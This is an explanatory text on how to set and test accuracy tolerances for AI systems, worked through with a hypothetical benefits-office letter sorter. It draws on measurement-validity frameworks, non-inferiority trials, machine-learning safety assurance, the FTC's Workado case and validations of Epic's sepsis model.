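Most of the expectations on the benefits office's list will still contain a word such as "urgent", "accurate" or "safe". To test one, the office has to decide what to count and which counts are good enough. A **tolerance** is the range of measured results within which a system is acceptable for its use. "At least 95% of urgent letters marked urgent" is a tolerance with only a lower limit. A tolerance can also have an upper limit. The office can't handle more than 600 letters a month in the urgent pile, and a sorter that marks fewer than 190 can't be catching 95% of the 200 urgent ones, so a monthly total below 190 or above 600 indicates a problem.

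### From a word to a measurement

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI face a problem that social scientists have worked on for over fifty years, which is how to measure abstract and often contested things such as democracy or media bias. They adapt a framework that Adcock and Collier published in a political science journal in 2001. It has four levels:

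- The background concept is everything that people mean by a word.
- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that somebody can observe.
- The measurement instruments are the procedures for observing them, such as a labelling guide, a classifier or a scoring rule.
- The measurements are the results.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. A team first chooses which groups to cover, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then searches the research literature for observable signs of demeaning text, such as comparisons of a group to animals or a disease. The systematized concept is the number of times these patterns occur in a model's output. The team chooses annotators, writes their guidelines and starts counting only after it has defined this concept.

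The team then questions the result. People with disabilities might object that the definition leaves out slurs, or the habit of calling them "inspirational". An audit might find a bug that drops one of the patterns from the total. Answering the objection would require revising the definition, not annotating more carefully, and the bug would still need its own fix.

Moving from the background concept to the systematized one is a concretion, so it needs a side-claim. Wallach and colleagues separately ask whether the instrument measures what the definition describes. They think developers often go from the background concept to the instrument without systematizing the concept first. Crowdworkers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, received only a general definition, so each had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. A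 written definition also lets more people object, since a caseworker can argue about what "urgent" means but probably not about a classifier's code.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) applies the same steps to every other part of a measurement. Its template for a measurement task amounts to "the [amount] of a [concept] in a [population] of [instances]". Each of the four parts needs its own definition and procedure. The table shows what the benefits office might write.

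| Part | In everyday words | Definition | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | How well it does | The share of urgent letters that the sorter marks urgent | Divide the urgent test letters marked urgent by all urgent test letters, and calculate a 95% confidence limit |
| Concept | Urgent | The writer could lose a home, food, heating or a legal right if nobody opens the letter for 15 working days | Two caseworkers read each letter separately, using a guide with examples, and a third settles disagreements |
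| Population | Our post | All letters that reach the office in the next six months, in any language | A random sample from the post room and the front desk |
| Instance | A letter | One envelope and everything in it | A scan of every page |

The last row matters because if the office scanned only first pages, an eviction notice stapled behind a covering letter would count as routine. Sampling from the wrong population can cause larger errors. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a team wants to know how often a search assistant stereotypes people in ordinary use. If the team samples conversations in which testers were trying to provoke the assistant, it will vastly overestimate the rate.

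Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't help anyone decide what to measure or what to do with the result. It can give the office a trustworthy figure of 96%, but the office still has to decide whether 96% is enough.

### Three ways to choose the limit

A team can base the tolerance on the harm an error causes, the performance of the process the AI system is replacing, or how much error the surrounding safeguards can handle.

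#### From the harm

Suppose that one in ten urgent letters that wait three weeks ends in serious harm, such as the loss of a home. A sorter that catches 95% of the 200 urgent letters each month leaves ten waiting, so about one tenant a month comes to serious harm. If the office would accept no more than one such case in six months, it can allow only about 1.7 late letters a month, which means the sorter has to catch about 99.2%. A manager who was comfortable with ten late letters a month may want this stricter limit after seeing that they could lead to someone losing a home.

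The figure of one in ten is the weak point. It is invented here, and a real office would probably never have measured it, but even a rough range would help. If the true figure were one in a hundred, the same reasoning would give a limit of about 92%.

Engineers use similar arithmetic. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, combine the number of stop signs that a self-driving car may miss per 1,000 miles with the number it will meet over that distance. If the car may miss one sign and will meet 500, for example, it can miss no more than 0.2% of them. To set the permitted number, they suggest looking at how a careful and competent human driver performs.

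#### From the process being replaced

Medical researchers have a formal method for comparing something new with what it replaces. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a fixed amount, the **non-inferiority margin**. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) gives the condition as

*C* − *T* < *M*

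where *C* is the effect of the established treatment (the control), *T* is the effect of the one under test and *M* is the margin, which the researchers fix in advance. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for *C* − *T* and check that its upper end is below *M*. A small trial that simply finds no difference won't pass, because its interval will be too wide to rule out a loss as large as *M*.

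In a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, limited how much higher the rate of interval cancers could be with AI. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read it and also helped them detect cancers. The interval cancer rate was the main outcome, and the margin was 20%, so the rate with AI could be at most 1.20 times the standard rate.

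There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The margin set beforehand allowed an increase of about a fifth, so the AI-supported process passed. It would have failed with a margin of 15%. The result makes an increase above the chosen margin unlikely, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

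Choosing the margin takes judgement. FDA says it can be no larger than the whole benefit of the old drug over a placebo, and is usually smaller, to preserve the part of the benefit that matters clinically. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) said in its earlier guideline on choosing a margin that no rule covers every clinical situation. With a generous margin, a drug can pass even when the trial shows it is worse than the old one, if the whole confidence interval lies between zero and *M*.

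A stricter margin requires more test letters. Suppose the clerk who used to sort the post caught 96% of urgent letters, and the sorter does too. By a standard calculation, the office would need to test each of them on about 1,500 urgent letters to have an 80% chance of showing that the sorter is within two percentage points of the clerk. For a margin of four points, it would need about 380 each. Testing both on the same letters would usually reduce these numbers. The office would also have to measure the clerk's accuracy on urgent letters, which it has probably never done.

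Careless testing makes this method unsafe in a way that other comparisons are not. EMA's consultation draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a poor trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, increasing the chance of a false pass. If the benefits office tested with letters headed "EVICTION NOTICE", the clerk and the sorter would both score nearly 100%, and the sorter would seem a perfect replacement. The office should also compare each new release with the clerk, because if each may be two points worse than the one before, five releases can lose ten points without any of them failing.

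#### From what safeguards can absorb

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe the University of York's method for assuring machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. They tell teams to consider other components that do the same job, and people who supervise the system, before deciding how well a model must perform. Either may justify a looser requirement. But they also mention automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, which makes a human supervisor less of a safeguard.

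Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, calculate how much looser the limit can be. In their simplified example, a car in Germany has a model that recognises stop signs. The probability that the model misses a sign, and that nothing warns the car of a possible mistake, must stay below 0.002. Their bound is

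*p*(unsafe) ≤ *p*(miss) × (1 − *p*(outside) − *p*(caught)) + *p*(outside)

where *p*(miss) is the miss rate that testing supports, *p*(outside) is the probability that the car is somewhere the test didn't cover, and *p*(caught) is the share of misses that a monitor catches while the car is driving. Each row of the table adds one consideration to those above it.

| Consideration | Highest acceptable miss rate in testing |
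|---|---|
| The test alone | 0.0020 |
| The car is outside the tested conditions 0.05% of the time, and each such case counts as a failure | 0.0015 |
| A monitor catches at least 30% of misses | 0.0021 |
| GPS detects nearly all the cases in which the car has left Germany, which are half of those outside the tested conditions | 0.0025 |
| One label in 1,000 in the test data is wrong | 0.0015 |

The monitor in the example caught 85 of about 200 misses, or 42%. Kläs and colleagues use 30%, the highest rate they can claim with 99.99% confidence. They also give no credit to more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar conditions, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a test leaves out.

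At the benefits office, a daily check of the routine pile would be such a safeguard. If a clerk finds nine in ten of the sorter's misses, a 95% limit on the sorter gives the same protection as a 99.5% limit without the clerk. But the clerk's rate has to hold for the letters the sorter got wrong, which are probably the hard ones. To support that rate with 95% confidence, the clerk would have to find 29 out of 29 such letters.

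The three methods can give different results. If the office's limit on harm requires a catch rate of 99.2% and the old clerk caught only 96%, then even before it bought the sorter, the office was causing more harm than it says it would accept. It has to improve the whole process or admit that it accepts more harm. Matching the clerk would be a reasonable minimum, but the office would still have to make that choice.

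### From a hazard to numbers at a pedestrian crossing

Hawkins and colleagues' main worked example in AMLAS draws on *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). The hazard is that a self-driving car fails to stop for someone on a crossing. Gauerhof and colleagues begin with a requirement for the whole car and work down to the software that finds people in camera images.

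| Level | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Car | It stops at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing | It could otherwise hit someone |
| Detection software | When the car is 50 metres away, the software identifies pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position | This is the last point at which the car can decide to stop comfortably |
| Performance: detection | It misses a pedestrian in no more than one video frame in five | The next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
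| Performance: position | It places pedestrians within 50 cm of where they are | The researchers judge this a sufficient safety margin |
| Robustness | It performs as required in all situations within the car's defined operating conditions, and despite defined faults such as a worn camera | The car will meet these situations, and cameras get scratched |

A reader can check each number because it comes with a reason. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that a car travelling at 60 km/h loses 20 km/h each second, and say that it needs about 50 metres to stop. At that constant rate, it would stop in three seconds after about 25 metres. It would travel 50 metres in three seconds if it didn't brake. If the 50-metre figure is a mistake, it errs on the safe side, but a reader couldn't have noticed it without the stated assumptions.

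The software marks each pedestrian with a box in the image, so the requirements also have to cover boxes. A box must contain the whole pedestrian, but its size must also be limited, because a box around the entire road would prevent the car from ever moving. AMLAS therefore includes a requirement that no box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the pedestrian. Gauerhof and colleagues had applied that limit to the boxes in the training and test data.

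Hawkins and colleagues then give examples of testable requirements. The software must locate a feature within 5 pixels and identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose. They do not derive the 0.93 from the hazard, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) reuses it in a safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. SMIRK's developers report that they validated the figure for their own system, which can show that SMIRK reaches 93% but not that 93% is safe enough.

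SMIRK's other limits address its two hazards. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but the driver can do nothing if it brakes for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone it mistakes for a person. The software may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 metres. In 99% of five-frame sequences, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one frame.

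Software can meet the 7% limit and still fail the five-frame condition. If misses were independent from frame to frame, software that missed exactly 7% of frames would satisfy the condition in only about 96% of sequences. A low rate per frame can also allow frequent errors. Paterson and colleagues allow a false stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames, but at 30 frames a second that could mean one every three or four seconds. The limit makes sense only if the component that decides when to brake ignores isolated detections.

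### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases. The probability that it gets through *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below *p*, a team needs a test so long that a system at the limit would have a probability of at most α of passing by luck. With no failures observed, this gives

*n* ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*).

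At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p*. To allow some failures, the team must add up the probabilities of every number of failures from zero to the maximum allowed, and find the smallest *n* for which the total is no more than 0.05. The table applies this to the benefits office. Only 2% of its letters are urgent, so a random sample has to be about 50 times as large as the number of urgent letters needed.

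| Limit on missed urgent letters | Misses allowed in the test | Urgent letters needed | Letters in a random sample, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 59 | 2,950 |
| 5% | 1 | 93 | 4,650 |
| 5% | 2 | 124 | 6,200 |
| 1% | 0 | 299 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 149,750 |

A sample of 2,950 letters is about six working days of post. The office would have to read them all, because it needs to find the letters that the sorter put in the wrong pile. Searching for the word "eviction" would be quicker, but it would fill the test with easy letters. Since the number of urgent letters in a sample varies, the office should keep drawing letters at random until it has 59 urgent ones.

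Testing a 0.1% limit would take 15 months of post, but the claim covers only six months. By the time the office finished, the supplier would probably have replaced release 3.

A longer test that permits a few misses can be a better choice than the shortest one, because it is less likely to reject a good sorter. A sorter that really catches 99% of urgent letters has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 without a miss. Its chance of passing rises to 76% with 93 letters and one permitted miss, and to 87% with 124 letters and two. All three tests are equally strict for a sorter at the 95% limit.

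The office has to choose among them before it starts testing. If it tests 59 letters, finds one miss and then adds 34 more to reach 93, a sorter whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so 59 copies of one landlord's standard eviction notice should count as one case.

With enough data, a system can fail many times and still pass. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues want 99.99% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.002. In a test of 100,000 images, a model at that limit would miss about 200 signs. To pass, a model has to miss fewer than 149.

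### Hard cases

#### Rare, severe errors

An average treats every error alike. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is much less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph, but a count of misread signs would count each as one error. The caseworker at the benefits office raised the same objection about notes from people who have run out of food, because a sorter could miss half of those notes and still meet the 95% limit.

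The pedestrian detector had the same problem. Gauerhof and colleagues trained one on public video and reported its miss rate, averaged over several settings for how readily it raises false alarms. The rate was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, and 62% when something hid most of the person. Distant people look small, and the car has to decide whether to stop while they are still far away. In most of the images, pedestrians were also much closer than 50 metres, so the data could not properly test the requirement.

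Combining several properties into one score can also hide a serious weakness. Paterson and colleagues combine their three stop-sign requirements (for missed signs, false signs and position) into one, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. They recognise that someone must then show that a model with this score meets all three. The benefits office would do better to keep a separate limit for letters about food. If that limit is too strict to test in a reasonable time, the office needs a safeguard, such as a rule that sends any letter mentioning food to the urgent pile.

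#### Outputs that vary between runs

Kläs and colleagues assume that a model in the same state always gives the same answer to the same input, so the only randomness is in which inputs arrive. But many language models choose their words partly at random, so a letter sorter built on one might mark the same letter urgent one day and routine the next.

In service, each letter goes through the sorter once, so a test that runs each letter once includes this variation in the right proportion, and the formula still works. Running 59 letters ten times each would not give the office 590 independent cases. A sorter that always missed the same 5% of urgent letters would have a 5% chance of getting through all 590 runs without a miss. If it did, the office would conclude from the formula for 590 cases that the miss rate was below about 0.5%.

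Repeated runs are useful when the claim is about consistency or people will use the system repeatedly. If a chatbot answers a question correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, someone who asks it ten times will get ten correct answers only about 60% of the time. The claim has to specify whether the limit applies to one answer or to all ten.

#### Graders that are models

Suppose the office adopts a second model to draft replies and wants no more than 5% of them to contain a false statement. Reading hundreds of replies is slow, so the office has another model grade them, but that model will also make mistakes.

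Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, that every wrong label hides a real failure, so the true failure rate is at most the measured rate plus the rate of wrong labels. If the grader is wrong about 2% of replies, the measured rate has to be below 3%, and the office needs 99 replies without a failure instead of 59. If the grader is wrong about 4.4%, the office needs 498. That is roughly the rate at which a human reviewer disagreed with the automatic validators that Yang and colleagues used to check prompt requirements. If the grader is wrong about 5%, no number of replies is enough.

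The assumption is pessimistic, since some wrong verdicts will be false alarms. But Kläs and colleagues note that cases that are hard to label are often hard for the tested model too. A grader from the same family as the drafting model might make the same factual mistakes, and so miss exactly the failures the office wants to find. The office should have caseworkers check a random sample of the grader's verdicts, including passes.

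Human graders are not perfect either. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled eye images. The measured errors of an unchanged model fell by 30% when the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels the three had agreed on through discussion.

#### Properties with no agreed measure

Experts disagree about how to define some terms. One example from Wallach and colleagues is regurgitation, in which a model reproduces pieces of its training data. A team has to decide whether a piece must be at least 30 tokens (words or parts of words) or at least 50, and whether a translation counts as a copy. A model could stay within a limit under one definition and exceed it under another, and the difference might matter to courts and publishers.

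When people disagree about a definition, a team can still write a testable claim by including the definition it chose. For example, "The model rarely regurgitates its training data" becomes "In ordinary use, fewer than one output in 10,000 contains 50 or more consecutive tokens from the training data." People who prefer 30 tokens can then see where they disagree. The team can also measure under both definitions. If the model stays within the limit under both, the dispute doesn't affect the decision. If it passes only at 50, somebody has to decide which definition fits the use, since more testing can't settle that question.

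A benefits office might want to claim that the replies its AI system drafts are "respectful". Tenants and caseworkers may never agree on a definition, and an average of their ratings could hide that the tenants found half the replies insulting. The office could instead set a limit on something narrower, such as the share of replies that a panel of tenants would be unhappy to receive. That would leave out much of what people mean by respect, so the claim should describe the panel's answers and avoid the word "respectful".

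## Stating which population a claim covers

Any limit holds for some cases and not others, so a claim has to name the cases it covers. The cases that matter to people relying on a system are its **served population**, the people or cases it will actually handle. At the benefits office, these are all the letters that pass through the sorter in the next six months. The served population is easy to confuse with four other groups.

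| Group | At the benefits office | How it can differ from the served population |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Old letters that caseworkers labelled | The letters may predate a change in the benefit rules |
| Test sample | The letters staff drew to check release 3 | A convenient source, such as one caseworker's files, leaves some kinds of letter out |
| Intended users | Caseworkers who open the piles | They read the labels but don't write the letters |
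| People affected | Tenants and their families | Some never write, and others hand in letters that bypass the sorter |

Medical researchers face the same problem with models that predict illness. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues argue in *Targeted validation* (2022) that such a model should be called "validated" only for a stated population and setting. Their main example is T-MACS, which estimates whether a patient arriving at an emergency department with chest pain is having a heart attack. Researchers developed it at a hospital in Manchester and tested it at others in the city. Those results support using it in Manchester, but a London hospital would need its own test and would learn little from a study done in Australia and New Zealand.

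Testing a model at a distant site doesn't in itself make the test better. According to Sperrin and colleagues, a team that built its model on a large sample from the hospital that will use it may not need an outside test, provided it corrects for the tendency of models to do better on the data used to build them.

### How often each kind of case occurs

Software engineers use the term **operational profile** for how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build it into their measure of reliability, the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong. For separate items such as letters, it is

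λ = Σ *I*(*x*) × Op(*x*)

where Op(*x*) is the probability that *x* is the next input, and *I*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. An error on a common kind of letter therefore adds more to λ than an error on a rare one. The definition treats successive inputs as independent.

Reliability therefore depends on both the system and its users. Two offices could run the same release of the sorter and get different error rates because different people write to them.

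Nobody can list the probability of every possible letter, so in practice a team sorts letters into a few kinds, measures the sorter on each and weights the results. For sensitivity, the weights have to be shares of the urgent letters. The office knows that 8% of all its letters are not in English. If the same is true of its urgent letters, the results might look like this:

| | English | Other languages | All |
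|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters a month | 184 | 16 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 72% | 95% |
| Urgent letters missed a month | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

The sorter meets its 95% limit, but it is more than nine times as likely to put an urgent letter in the routine pile if the letter is in a language other than English. The 16 urgent letters in other languages make up 8% of the urgent post and 45% of the misses.

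The weights are also easy to get wrong. People who write in other languages may be in urgent trouble more often than other tenants. If 24 of the 200 urgent letters were in other languages instead of 16, the same sorter would catch 94% overall and fail to meet its limit.

### Testing a claim about a small group

A test of the whole post would probably not expose the problem. The smallest sample that can support a 95% limit is 59 urgent letters, and about five of those would be in other languages. A sorter that misses 28% of such letters has about a one in five chance of getting all five right.

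The office could write a separate claim that the sorter marks at least 95% of urgent letters in languages other than English as urgent. To test it, the office would need 59 such letters. Only 16 in every 10,000 letters are of this kind, so a random sample would have to contain about 36,900 letters, which is almost four of the six months of post that the claim covers.

A bad result would come much sooner. If the sorter really catches 72% of these letters, the first miss will come, on average, after three or four of them, or about a week of post. Supporting the claim for a good sorter takes the full four months, but it would be a mistake to skip the test for that reason.

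The office can reduce the work by seeking out urgent cases. If staff set aside every letter in another language, they have to read only about 2,950 to find 59 urgent ones. They read less but save no time, because that many letters still take almost four months to arrive. To save time, the office could run old letters through the sorter, if it has kept scans, or ask advice centres for letters they have helped tenants write. The advice centre letters would be good for finding failures but poor for estimating the failure rate, since people who go to an advice centre may write clearer letters than people who don't.

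The office should weight letters it collects this way before adding them to the main sample. If it tested equal numbers of urgent letters in English and other languages, it would find a sensitivity of about 84.5%, which would not reflect the mix of letters it actually receives.

The office could instead state a weaker claim. Fourteen urgent letters without a miss would support a limit of 80%, and that many would arrive in less than a month. But a sorter at that limit misses about three of the 16 urgent letters each month, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. The office could also restrict the claim to English. A person would then need to read the other 800 letters, about 40 each working day.

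### What a flag means when urgent letters are rare

Some people rely on the sorter's flags being right. A caseworker who opens the urgent pile and finds mostly routine letters may start to skim. The share of flags that are right depends on **prevalence**, the share of all cases that are urgent, as well as on sensitivity and **specificity**, the share of routine letters that the sorter leaves in the routine pile:

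share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table shows what happens to 10,000 letters when sensitivity and specificity are both 95%.

| | 2% of letters are urgent | 10% of letters are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters flagged | 190 | 950 |
| Routine letters flagged | 490 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 68% |
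| Urgent letters missed | 10 | 50 |

At the benefits office, where 2% of letters are urgent, more than 70% of flags would be wrong. The urgent pile would also hold 680 letters, above the office's limit of 600. If a rule change raised the urgent share to 10%, caseworkers would find the flags much more trustworthy, even though the sorter would be no better and the routine pile would contain five times as many urgent letters.

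Suppliers often test on equal numbers of each kind of case because this takes less labelling. In such a test, 95% of this sorter's flags would be right, which would be accurate for that test but of no use to an office where one letter in 50 is urgent.

### A text detector that was tested on research abstracts

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The case centred on a mismatch between populations. Workado claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate and could recognise text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

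According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not built, trained or tested the model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from their test on academic text. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text.

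The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado could have found the mismatch by reading those results.

The two lower figures are easy to mix up. The FTC's April 2025 announcement gave 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, but in the complaint this is the model's sensitivity, the share of AI-written text that it detected. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model was right about 96% of the human ones. A marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will pass as human would do little better with the tool than with a coin toss, as the complaint puts it, while a student who fears a false accusation would care about the 96%. That figure applies to the texts in the students' test and might be different for school essays.

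Workado settled, and the FTC commissioners approved the final order 3–0. The order bars the company from advertising the effectiveness of any such detector without competent and reliable evidence, the FTC reported. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado must also describe that evidence on its website. Most important, the evidence must support the claim as customers will read it, because the other two requirements wouldn't help much if the company could cite the test on abstracts.

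### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

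*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

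Differing definitions of sepsis partly explain this gap, which people often cite as a model failing on a new population. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to those definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when clinicians acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores generated after clinicians had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. Epic's claim and the hospitals' expectation differed in both the definition of sepsis and the patients covered.

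Comparing hospitals within one study gives better evidence about populations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for the first version of the model from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. Across the nine sites that belonged to a single hospital network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two of those sites where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of admissions.

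#### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust with their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. It outperformed the old version at all four, so the 2021 figures should not be used to judge it. But Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025.

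The new version also varied between sites. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis, among those in the analysis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
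| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer cases than it expected, and possibly far fewer. The table also shows a limit of the prevalence calculation for the benefits office, which kept sensitivity and specificity fixed. MetroHealth's flags were right more often than Michigan's because its specificity was higher, even though its rate of sepsis was less than half Michigan's, which alone would have made them right less often. A hospital therefore can't rely on a calculation that combines its own prevalence with another hospital's sensitivity and specificity.

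The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour with no blood count available, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour without one. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model helps none of them, it catches about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases in time. A hospital that relies on the model to monitor every patient should use the lower figure.

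An overall figure can also look good because most cases are easy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, where clinicians did not see the scores. With the definition of sepsis that Epic used in training, the AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 visits. But 68% of these were emergency visits by people who went home, of whom about 0.3% had sepsis. A ward doctor needs the figure for patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis. For them, the AUROC was only 0.75.

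### How many hospitals test models on their own patients

Most American hospitals that use predictive models now report some local testing. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their health records. The table gives the share of these hospitals that had evaluated models with data from their own hospital or health system.

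| | At least a few models | All or most models | All or most models in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 63% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 44% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | Not in the survey |

Size and money seem to affect how much hospitals test their models. Among independent hospitals, 41% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of those in larger systems.

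These figures probably overstate how well hospitals test their models. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and usually one person, often the chief information officer, answered for the whole hospital. When asked about testing for bias, 21% of respondents didn't know. Because the survey asked about "your hospital or health system", a small rural hospital could also count a test done at its system's main site. The nine networked hospitals in the review by Patel and colleagues show that such a test may reveal little about how a model performs at the smaller hospital. The survey did not ask what the tests found, or whether a bad result had ever stopped anyone from using a model.

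### Who decides which groups get their own claim

The survey asked who is accountable for evaluating models, and 74% of hospitals named more than one body. The most common were a special committee for predictive AI (66%) and heads of department (60%). Having several accountable bodies could mean that checking is thorough, or that each body assumes another has checked how the model performs across patient groups.

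Checklists tend to leave open which populations a claim should cover. The Coalition for Health AI's draft *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (June 2024) includes a question about whether a team will compare outcomes across "all relevant socio-demographic subgroups", but someone still has to decide which subgroups are relevant. The draft does have one person report the evidence and another review it. In its sample entry, the reporter notes that Black patients had more emergency admissions than others at the same risk threshold. The reviewer accepts the entry only in part and asks which threshold the team chose and why.

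The benefits office can't make a separate claim for every group. A sorter that catches 99% of urgent letters in every group has a 55% chance of passing each 59-letter test, so it would pass the tests for all of five groups only about 5% of the time. The office would either reject nearly every good sorter or need much larger tests.

It makes sense to start with groups for which there is reason to expect worse results, such as speakers of languages that were rare in the training data, and groups for which a miss does unusual harm. The second kind may not be demographic. People who have run out of food are a group here because of the harm they could suffer if their letters wait. Caseworkers and tenants' advisers are likely to know these groups, and the supplier probably isn't. But whoever is accountable for missed letters should decide which groups to include, because leaving a group out means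 accepting an unknown error rate for it. That person should record which groups the office considered and left out, so that others can object.

### When the data on a group are missing

Staff can see what language a letter is in, but they usually can't tell whether its writer is disabled. An office that has never recorded disability can't compare results for disabled and non-disabled writers. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the racial gap in a hospital risk score only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race.

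In the data from Dutta and colleagues, 13.9% of visits had no recorded race. Those patients had sepsis less often than average (2.1% against 2.9%), so they were not a random sample, and leaving them out would change the result. Even where race was recorded, the "multiracial or other" category had only 36 sepsis cases in more than five months at nine hospitals, too few to say much about that group.

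If someone elsewhere has measured the system's performance on the group, a team can use that result. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the population in a test and the one a model will serve a "validation gap", and suggest narrowing it by reweighting. For instance, the supplier might have tested the sorter in a city where 30% of urgent letters were in languages other than English, and found a sensitivity of 97% on English letters and 72% on the rest, or 89.5% overall. The benefits office can apply its own shares, 92% and 8%, to those results and expect an overall sensitivity of 95%.

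This assumes that the sorter does equally well on each group in both cities. If the other city's letters were mostly in Spanish and the office's are mostly in Somali, the 72% may be badly wrong, and reweighting would produce a precise-looking number that hides the error. The office should write the assumption down next to the estimate. It could then check a few dozen Somali letters, too few to support a 95% limit but enough to notice if the sorter does very badly on them.

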